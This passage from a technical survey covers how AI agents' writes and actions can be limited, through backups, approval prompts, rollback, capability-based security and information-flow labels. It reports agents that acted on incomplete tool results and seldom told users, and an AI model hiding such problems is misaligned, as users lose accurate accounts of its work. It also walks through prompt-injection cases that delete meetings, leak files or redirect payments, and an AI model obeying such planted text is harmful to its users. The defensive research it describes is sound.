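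| Read and write, no backup | All 50,000 records | Permanent loss of all 50,000 records | Rebuild what is possible from invoices, emails and the customers themselves |

The worst possible leak is the same in every row. Read-only access prevents the worst change, and Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to the live database.

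Even when a database keeps earlier versions of its records, undoing an agent's changes can take a lot of work. Say the agent wrongly changes 400 delivery addresses on Monday morning and somebody notices on Wednesday, after staff have made 1,200 correct changes to other records. Restoring the whole database from a copy made before the agent's changes would fix the addresses but erase the staff's work. Restoring only the 400 records would avoid that, but if customers had since updated 15 of those addresses, a person would have to check which version was right. Neither method would recover parcels that went to the wrong houses on Tuesday.

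The company can use saved versions and backups to restore data that the agent has overwritten or deleted, but it has no similar way to reverse a leak. So if good backups exist and the agent can't change or delete them, the company should limit reading and outgoing traffic more strictly than writing. If there is no backup, it should first take away the agent's right to overwrite and delete. Bank details and other records that trigger immediate action need strict limits on writing even with backups, since a payment may go out before anyone restores the old account number.

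### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard.

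The 0.8% rate is per call, and a long job can involve hundreds of calls. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time. This is only a rough guide to how quickly small rates add up, because real calls aren't independent. An agent that answers customers' emails will take many irreversible actions, while one that edits code may take none.

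Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call, because a deleted file can be recovered only if somebody has a copy. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools available to agents, not how often agents used them. They classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 333 (62%) in the class for calls that need no undoing, such as reads. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class. The ratings are drafts and may overstate how reversible the tools are. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible class and six moved to a more reversible one.

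The two studies are compatible. Many tools can take irreversible actions, but agents spend most of their time reading and making small edits. Neither study shows how many irreversible actions were mistakes.

### Asking a person first

Human approval is the usual safeguard for risky writes. Its value depends more on how often people refuse dangerous requests than on how often they approve requests overall. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Anthropic's finding that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, often the first evidence cited against human approval, is therefore not very informative on its own.

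In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of this, which Willison described on his blog. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own files, and Anthropic had just made auto mode the default for many users. But ordinary users would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

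Most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Zhong, Liao and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking request to build a project. If the project includes a malicious package, the same command can read the user's login key and change their terminal settings, and even an expert can't see that from the prompt.

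Sandboxing addresses fatigue by reducing the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the company's sandbox cut them by 84% in internal use. That leaves more time for each prompt, but Anthropic did not report whether its staff read the remaining ones more carefully. The sandbox also lets the agent edit and delete files in the workspace without asking, so undoing those changes depends on version control or backups.

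Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. These developers seem to review access to secrets more closely than the actions that could send those secrets out.

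Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents may not be the cause, but warnings alone apparently aren't enough to make people review actions closely.

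Surveyed developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved destructive commands, changes to production settings and access to sensitive data without careful review. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The survey relied on self-reports and did not use a representative sample, so the differences between groups are more useful than the exact percentages.

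Some users watch the agent instead of approving each step. In Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching can work well when an agent goes off track slowly over half an hour, but it would have been little use in September, when the whole loss took less than two minutes.

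*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. This would help people save their attention for the few requests that need it. But the program that writes the prompt would have to know about backups, links to other folders and anything else that affects whether the action can be undone.

### Rolling back

Rollback lets an agent act first and have its mistakes corrected later. The simplest method is to take a snapshot, a copy of files or data saved at one moment. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before any action it classifies as destructive, such as overwriting a file or changing a database.

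Restoring a snapshot works best when nothing else has changed since it was taken. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one, and restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases. Failure was inevitable, because restoring a full snapshot discards every change made after it. Saving only the parts that a change affects avoids the problem if the system knows exactly which parts those are.

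Waghmare and Sufi tested a gentler method, the three-way merge, on text files. It compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edits. It kept a colleague's later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped. The researchers also found that some standard undo procedures are incomplete. For instance, the documented way to reverse a Git commit didn't restore a merge that was in progress at the time.

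Staging avoids much of this by delaying the change. The agent works on what looks like the real disk, but its edits go into a separate layer, and the original files stay as they were until the user accepts the edits. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, works this way. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it.

In tests, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the changes were still in the staging layer, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from users with it.

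With staging, the 48,218 files would have stayed on the disk until the developer accepted their deletion, and a list that long is hard to overlook. One wrong digit among hundreds of sensible edits is much easier to miss, so staging still relies on a kind of review that people do badly. Staging alone also does not prevent leaks. YoloFS has separate rules that stop an agent from reading sensitive files.

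Databases have long used transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent is moving money between two accounts and the second step fails, the database cancels the first step too. This protection ends once the database commits the transaction, because other people and programs may then act on the new data.

After that, the only option may be compensation, a further action that offsets the first. A shop can't unsend a payment, but it can ask for a refund. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those with no remedy. Once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, no planning can avoid the burden of compensating for it. Developers can only reduce that burden beforehand, for example by adding a cancel function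 to a tool or moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

Rollback fails outside the system for the same reason. A snapshot contains only the state that the system controls, and a sent email is in someone else's mailbox. *Parallax* acknowledges this limit and calls for human approval before irreversible external actions. *ChronoMem* (2026), a system that restores earlier versions of an agent's memory, doesn't restore outside services either. Rewinding the conversation undoes even less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it reverses neither file edits nor requests the agent has sent.

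Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new damage. If the agent paid an invoice after that point, it may have no record of the payment and pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, lists such duplicates among the ways these systems fail. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any rollback mechanism.

Agents may also be more willing to act when an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act even though their tools had returned incomplete information. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another version, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Users are unlikely to undo an action if they don't know that anything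 went wrong.

The most practical remedy for harmful external actions is to delay them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which a system held external actions in a buffer and checked them before carrying them out, which reduced irreversible mistakes. If an email is held for ten minutes, for example, the user can delete it before it is sent. But a person or program has to check it in that time, and the delay would be a serious drawback for an agent that answers customers in a live chat.

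## Capability-based security: limiting what an agent can write to

If an agent cannot make a harmful change, nobody has to undo it. But agents can usually do far more than their tasks require, because they run with the user's rights. On an ordinary computer, any program a person starts can change every file that person can change, even if it only shows the weather. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning rights a program has only because of who runs it.

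Capability-based security removes ambient authority. A capability here is a reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it, not a measure of a model's skill. A program can't forge a capability and can get one only by receiving it or by deriving it from one it already holds. Without a capability for a file, the program can't access the file even if it knows the file's name.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp draft.txt final.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program opens both files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The command `cat < draft.txt > final.txt` has the same result, but the command shell opens the files and passes the program two file descriptors. Each descriptor is a number that the operating system ties to an open file and to the right to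 read or write it. The program needs only those two descriptors, but ordinary Unix also leaves it all the user's other rights. The descriptors limit what the program can do only once a sandbox removes those other rights.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different, even though a program's capabilities look much like its row in the access matrix. The incident that gave the confused deputy its name shows the practical difference most clearly.

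### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, which turned customers' code into programs the machine could run, in a folder called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

1. Tymshare changed the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, and to save them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
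2. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler the right to write to any file in SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records.
4. A customer who had learned that name gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change BILL, and the compiler's code for writing debugging output had been correct until step 2. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other folders, because customers needed it to do so. It couldn't refuse all writes to SYSX, because some people were entitled to save files there. Banning the name BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, including STAT.

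Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own rights or the customer's. This solved the original problem, but some programs needed more than two sources of rights, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer who can't write to BILL couldn't supply a capability for it. The compiler would never have to look at a file name or work out whose rights apply. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) passes on Hardy's maxim not to separate designation from authority. This means that whoever names an object should also have to provide the right to use it.

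An agent with the user's full credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a supplier emails Ana a price list and asks her to save it as "contracts.xlsx" in her company's shared folder, which already contains a file with that name. Ana asks her agent to deal with the email.

| Tymshare | Ana's agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler can write to anything in SYSX | The agent can write to anything Ana can |
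| A customer names the output file | A supplier names the output file |
| The system checks the compiler's rights | The storage service checks Ana's login |
| The billing records are lost | The contracts are lost |

The supplier could never have written to the folder directly, and the email doesn't have to look like an attack.

Developers often limit agents by choosing which tools to give them, but this doesn't limit what an agent can write to with those tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools are available but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a "save file" tool can then overwrite any file its login allows it to change.

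Capabilities work less well for an agent than for a compiler in one respect: a language model chooses which capability to use each time, whereas Tymshare's programmers could decide once, in code, that debugging output always goes to the customer's file. If Ana's agent holds one capability for the contracts and another for the price lists, a persuasive email can still get it to use the wrong one. The protection is much stronger if the agent doesn't hold the capability for the contracts during that task.

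### Passing on less, and taking it back

Anyone who holds a capability can make a weaker one from it, usually by putting a small program called a forwarder between the new capability's holder and the object. The forwarder holds the original capability and passes on only some requests, such as reads. The weaker capability can never allow more than the original, so an agent can safely give a helper part of its own access.

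CapScope, a research system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), applies capability-based security to teams of agents. It sets a fixed limit on authority for the whole task before the main agent reads any text from the project, then derives each sub-agent's rights from that limit. Hostile text in the project may lead the main agent to request more rights for a sub-agent, but it can't raise the limit.

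Append-only access is a particularly useful weak capability for writing. The holder can add new entries but can't alter or remove old ones. This kind of access suits logs, notes and calendars. A right to write but not delete offers less protection than it seems to, because a program that can overwrite a file can replace everything in it.

Revocation means cancelling a capability after handing it over. A forwarder makes this easy, since its owner can switch it off. EROS, a capability-based operating system, also used version numbers. According to Shapiro (2004), the system raised an object's version number when it withdrew the object, and capabilities with the old number stopped working. Critics claimed to have proved that capability systems couldn't support revocation. Miller and Shapiro replied that those proofs covered only who held which references, and left out what a program such as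 a forwarder can do between the holder and the object.

*CreepScope* (2026) points out that checking every call is different from keeping an agent's rights to a minimum over time. An agent may need the right to edit a file for one minute and still have it a week later, even if every call that week was correctly authorised.

Revocation also can't undo everything an agent has done. As Zhou and Zhang explain, it stops future reads but doesn't remove copies the agent has already made. It also doesn't cancel requests the agent has already sent to other services. If a request times out, nobody may know whether it succeeded. Revocation then prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one worked.

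### When read-only access allows writing

Read-only access to a folder doesn't necessarily protect the files in it. In Unix, write permission on a folder covers adding, removing and renaming files. A program without that permission can still change the contents of a file in the folder if the file's own permissions allow it.

Access to a folder can also let an agent change files outside it. If the folder holds a saved key to a cloud account, an agent that can only read the folder can copy the key and use it to delete the user's cloud files. A link inside the folder may lead to a writable file elsewhere, so Anthropic advises working out where a link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

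Capability systems have the same weakness, since a read-only object may contain a capability for reading and writing something else. EROS dealt with this by using "weak" capabilities. Any capability a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak too.

Suppose a folder called Projects contains a capability to read and write a file called Budget. An agent with ordinary read-only access to Projects can take out the Budget capability and overwrite the file. If the agent has weak access to Projects, it gets a reduced copy that only allows reading. Write w(c) for the weak version of a capability c. The rule is then:

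fetch(w(c), i) = w(fetch(c, i))

where i is the position of the item to fetch. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a weak capability every time, so the agent can follow a chain of any length without finding something it can write to. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, UNSW (2002), call this transitive read-only access.

The rule works because the operating system tracks which items are capabilities and can weaken them when it passes them on. It can't do that to a password in a text file, which is just a string of characters. So protecting the cloud files from changes requires stopping the agent from *reading* the key. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs. The virtual machine gets only a token with reduced rights for that session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login.

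### Adding one event to a calendar

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a dentist appointment on 9 March 2027, from 10:00 to 10:30. Earlier in the session, the agent read an email with a hidden instruction to delete every meeting with the bank.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 37 operations in Google Calendar's programming interface. Google groups them into 17 scopes, which are named bundles of operations that a user can grant to another program. With the broadest scope, the agent can read, change or delete any event and change who can see the calendar, so if it follows the hidden instruction, it will delete the meetings.

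The agent needs only to create one event. A developer could write a forwarder that runs outside the agent, holds the calendar login and offers a single operation, addEvent(title). The forwarder fixes the date, time and calendar, and keeps the guest list empty. It accepts a short title from the agent, creates the event and then shuts off.

| What the agent holds | The most it can do if hijacked |
|---|---|
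| The whole calendar interface | Read, change or delete every event; share the calendar with a stranger |
| The right to create events on 9 March 2027 | Fill the day with false events and send invitations to strangers |
| The capability for this one event | Give the event a misleading title, or never create it |

Fixing the guest list matters because a calendar may email everyone invited to an event. If the agent could choose the guests, it could put private information in the title and invite the attacker.

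The forwarder also helps if the connection fails halfway. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the service can detect a repeat. They warn that an agent may make a new plan after a timeout and send a slightly different request, which the service would treat as new. The forwarder can attach the identifier itself. If the calendar supports them, the agent can try again without creating two appointments.

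The example is easy because the user knew the time in advance. If the user asks the agent to find a free half-hour next week and book it, the agent has to see when the user is busy. Google has scopes that reveal only busy times, not event details. The forwarder could then accept any time within that week. The agent could do a little more harm than before, but it still couldn't delete the meetings with the bank.

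### An allowed address allows everything there

In the Cowork leak described earlier, files left through a permitted connection to Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted addresses as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as a "capability grant".

The token check Anthropic added narrows the grant. The check has to run inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

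The file with the hidden instructions also contained an access key for the attacker's account, and the agent used the key. The key worked much like a capability, since it identified an account and carried the right to write to it. A designer therefore has to control which capabilities an agent can acquire while it works, as well as which ones it starts with.

A list of addresses wouldn't be enough in the calendar example either, because protecting the events requires checking both the operation and the event it affects.

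### Four systems for limiting agents

Most recent systems for agents compare each request with a set of permissions, so they are not capability systems in Hardy's sense. Like capability systems, they are meant to replace the user's full rights with a few specific ones. They differ from one another mainly in what they control.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a set of resources plus an action, such as "read" on the calendar for June 2026. A calendar application can separate "create" from "write", so that an agent can add events but not change or delete existing ones. To check a request, AC4A subtracts each granted permission from what the request needs, and allows the request if nothing remains. For example, suppose an agent has permission to read 1 to 10 June and 11 to 30 June, and asks to read 8 to 12 June. Subtracting the first permission leaves 11 and 12 June,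 and subtracting the second leaves nothing, so AC4A allows the request.

The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website through a browser. AC4A covers the parts of the page that the agent is not allowed to use. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a simple game and a flight-booking task that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the agent from reading July's calendar when it had permission only for June, and from booking a flight until the user allowed that particular flight. The demonstrations did not measure how often AC4A stops attacks.

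AC4A depends on someone describing each application correctly. If the description of an operation omits a resource, AC4A won't check for it. On web pages, anything the description doesn't mention stays visible and usable. A redesign that adds a delete button could therefore let the agent delete things without permission.

**Progent** (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy to limit which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. A language model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model then proposes allowing the agent to read recent mail and post messages.

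A separate program, which uses logic instead of a language model, then compares the policies. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent can apply a policy change automatically if it only removes rights. A change that adds one right needs approval, even if it removes ten others. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically limit messages to that person. If a hostile email leads the model to propose adding permission to forward the inbox to a stranger, that change needs approval.

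The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it could see an attack. The comparison of policies added nothing to the 1.0% result, because that setting approved whatever the model proposed. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a careful user would have had few decisions to make. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

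Progent prevents fewer attacks on newer models because fewer succeed without it. In AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent and 0.5% with it. The AgentDojo tests always allowed non-sensitive read-only tools, so they mainly tested limits on writing and sending.

**MiniScope** controls the scopes an agent gets. It takes the agent's plan and looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers it. Let xᵥ be 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if not. MiniScope minimises

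Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

on condition that every call in the plan has at least one chosen scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. This takes some calculation because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through several routes. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scope, and it keeps the real login away from the agent.

When asked to pick the scopes themselves, leading commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

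Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six with more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector could use 12 operations but needed only five. OpenAI advertised its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector had a similar optional permission.

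This is some of the better evidence that designers neglect write access, though it is weaker than it first appears. The connector had permission to delete data, but ChatGPT couldn't necessarily use that permission because the connector offered only tools for reading. The extra permission would matter if someone took over the connector or added a new tool to it. The findings date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the permissions since.

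**AgentBound** (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to an agent. It runs each server in a container, a closed-off environment that starts with no access to the user's files. A manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, and the user approves specific folders and addresses. The manifest lists reading, writing and deleting files separately, but the software that enforces it may treat writing and deleting as one permission.

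A language model wrote manifests for 296 popular servers. About 74% of the servers needed to read files and 49% needed to write them, so blocking all writing would have interfered with about half of them. Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 servers to check the manifests and reported that 80.9% were correct, but they received only 21 clear verdicts, 17 of them favourable. A more thorough check compared the manifests for 48 servers with ones that two researchers wrote by hand, and 96.5% of the individual entries agreed. Most errors left out a right that the server needed, which would have broken a tool rather than exposed the user.

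In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked nine attacks, including one in which a fake maps server tried to contact an unapproved address. It couldn't stop a time server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attacker, because making payments was a permitted action. The container added less than a millisecond to each operation.

### Someone has to choose the grants

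These limits don't help if the user grants the agent too many permissions. Sharma and Grossman leave the choice of permissions outside the scope of AC4A. Progent and MiniScope choose them automatically, on the assumption that the user's request or the agent's plan shows what the task requires.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where several sets are each as small as possible and none contains another. For example, one set might let an agent read ten calendars, while another lets it edit one. MiniScope would choose the set with fewer operations. Its default weighting treats reading an event and deleting one as equally serious, so it might grant one destructive right to avoid granting three harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different weighting. Giving deletion a much higher weight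 than reading would be an obvious improvement for data without backups.

Calculating an agent's permissions from its plan also doesn't test whether the plan was sensible. An agent asked for sales totals might tidy the company's spreadsheet before adding up the figures, or it might work on a private copy. Only the first plan requires permission to change the original. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest choosing the plan and the permissions together. If G is the set of rights the agent already has and A(π) is the set plan π needs, the agent should look for a good enough plan with A(π) ⊆ G and ask for more rights only if it finds none.

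Ordinary software partly solves this problem without any calculation. When a user picks a file in an "open" window, the choice both identifies the file and shows that the user wants the program to have it. Agents can use the same method for attachments and folders. It works less well for a job like "sort out my inbox", where the user relies on the agent to find the relevant items.

It is hard to say which method chooses best. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them. It argues that tests should also measure how often a system wrongly refuses requests and how much it burdens users, since a system can stop every attack by refusing every request.

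### Plans change during the work

Agents often need wider access partway through a job, as in Progent's example of the email from Alice. Attackers can target permissions that expand on request, because a planted request can arrive in the same email as a legitimate one.

Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The agent first gets enough access to explore, then proposes a plan, and the user approves any further rights that the plan needs. This works well with limits on writing, because an agent can usually explore without changing anything. But it exposes more data to the agent in the first stage, so the agent should not be able to send data out until the second.

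AC4A lets users decide what happens when an agent is refused access. The agent can ask for permission, look for a way to proceed without it, or have a language model identify the missing permission for the user to approve. A fourth setting, called YOLO, automatically grants whatever permission the model identifies. Sharma and Grossman describe it as "not secure at all" beyond keeping a record.

Capabilities can make approval requests more specific, though users may still approve them carelessly. For example, "Allow one new event on 9 March?" is easier to judge than "Allow access to your calendar?"

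### A permitted write can still be false

A capability controls who can write to an object, but not whether the content is true. An agent that may change only the account number in one supplier's record can still enter the attacker's number from a malicious invoice. AgentBound failed in this way with the redirected payments. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the rights a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product.

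Narrow capabilities reduce this risk where someone can fix the content in advance. The calendar forwarder set the date and time before the agent could act on the hostile email, so the email couldn't change them. The same approach works for a payment if the user types the account number. It fails when the number must come from a document, because the agent or another program must then decide whether to trust the document.

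Making that decision requires knowing where a value came from, which an ordinary capability doesn't record. CaMeL, a research system for agents, labels individual pieces of data with their sources and permitted readers. It calls these labels "capabilities", although they are not capabilities in the ordinary sense.

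## Integrity labels: limiting what written data can influence

An agent that finds an account number in a document can safely send money to that account only if the system has tracked where the number came from. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and copying them to everything made from that data, as Louck's defence does with saved memories. The system blocks an action if the labels on its inputs break a rule.

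Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gave each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. If the agent makes z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ means taking the more restrictive option for each label. One untrusted input makes z untrusted, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. So if Ana and Ben may read the budget, and Ana and a supplier may read an email, only Ana may read a summary of the two.

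### An email, a summary and a payment

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise a supplier's email and then pay £1,200 to the account it mentions.

1. The email is untrusted because an outsider wrote it.
2. The agent's summary is also untrusted, even if every word of it is the agent's own.
3. The agent takes the account number from the summary, so the number is untrusted.
4. The agent calls the payment tool. Ana typed the amount, so that is trusted, but the tool's rule requires a trusted recipient too. The system blocks the payment.

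The email could also influence a payment without supplying any of its details. If it says that an old invoice is overdue, the agent might decide to pay that invoice using an account number from the company's own register. The decision therefore needs its own label, which combines the labels of everything the model had read when it made the decision. Costa and colleagues' rule for actions with real consequences covers both kinds of influence. For a payment it is:

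ℓ(decision) ⊔ ℓ(recipient) ⊔ ℓ(amount) = T

### Noninterference

The formal goal behind such rules is noninterference. For integrity, it means that two runs that differ only in untrusted data must make the same protected changes. Let u be the user's instructions, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all the data the agent could read. Write d₁ =ᴛ d₂ if the two versions contain the same trusted data, and Prot(u, d) for the protected changes that the agent makes. Then:

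d₁ =ᴛ d₂ ⟹ Prot(u, d₁) = Prot(u, d₂)

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the comparison has to use either the same random choices in both runs or the probabilities of the outcomes.

Ana's request can't satisfy this condition. If the email gives one account number in the first run and another in the second, an agent that does what she asked will pay a different account in each run. A system can refuse the request or make an exception to noninterference, and the main designs differ mostly in which exceptions they allow.

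Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too strict for practical agents. They proved a weaker property, which stops secret data from flowing directly to an outsider but allows some indirect leaks. For example, if an agent emails Ben only when a bank balance is low, Ben can learn that the balance is low from getting an email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for a small programming language for agents, with the proof checked in Lean. The guarantee does not cover whether a run finishes, so an attacker might be able to prevent a payment but not redirect it. The language has an explicit command for endorsement, or declaring untrusted data trustworthy, so an auditor can find every exception to the guarantee by searching for that command.

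### CaMeL: planning without seeing the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two language models, an arrangement Willison had proposed earlier. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, a planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data, and writes a short Python program for the task. A separate program, the interpreter, runs it. When the task involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that can't use tools.

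For Ana, the program would read the email, use the quarantined model to extract the account number and call the payment tool. An instruction in the email to make another payment would have no effect, because the planning model never receives it and the program contains only one payment. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps.

This separation doesn't protect the account number. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an injection in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so the agent gave the attacker access.

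CaMeL's labels for sources and permitted readers are meant for such cases. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, a policy checks these labels before each tool call. A policy could require the ID to come from a trusted source, which would stop the attack but also block the owner's request when the message was genuine.

These checks can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues reported in 2026 that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Their own agent did about as well as CaMeL with the checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL more favorably, as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

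### FIDES: labels on the planner's context

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model read tool results during a task and change its plan in response. The simplest way to do this safely is to give the model's whole context a single integrity label, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy. However, one untrusted email in the context then blocks most consequential actions for the rest of the task.

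FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data that would lower the context's label. The planning model receives only a variable name, such as "email 1 body", which it can pass to a tool or a quarantined model. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed in May 2025, with no attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, context labels and checks | FIDES, with checks |
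|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Travel is an exception because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. The checks therefore did not hinder the ordinary agent on travel tasks, while GPT-4o's trouble using variables limited FIDES. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

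Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks, no attack succeeded against either agent. But they had labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company setting up an agent has no list of the data that attacks will use, and if it wrongly labels a data source as trusted, the checks will let that source's instructions through.

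FIDES can also restrict a quarantined model's answer to a short list of options, such as yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because one bit is too little to carry a hidden instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that one bit can still be decisive. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, an attacker needs only a false "yes". Restricting the answer limits how an attacker can influence the agent, but it doesn't limit the resulting harm. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests.

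### Asking a person to trust the data

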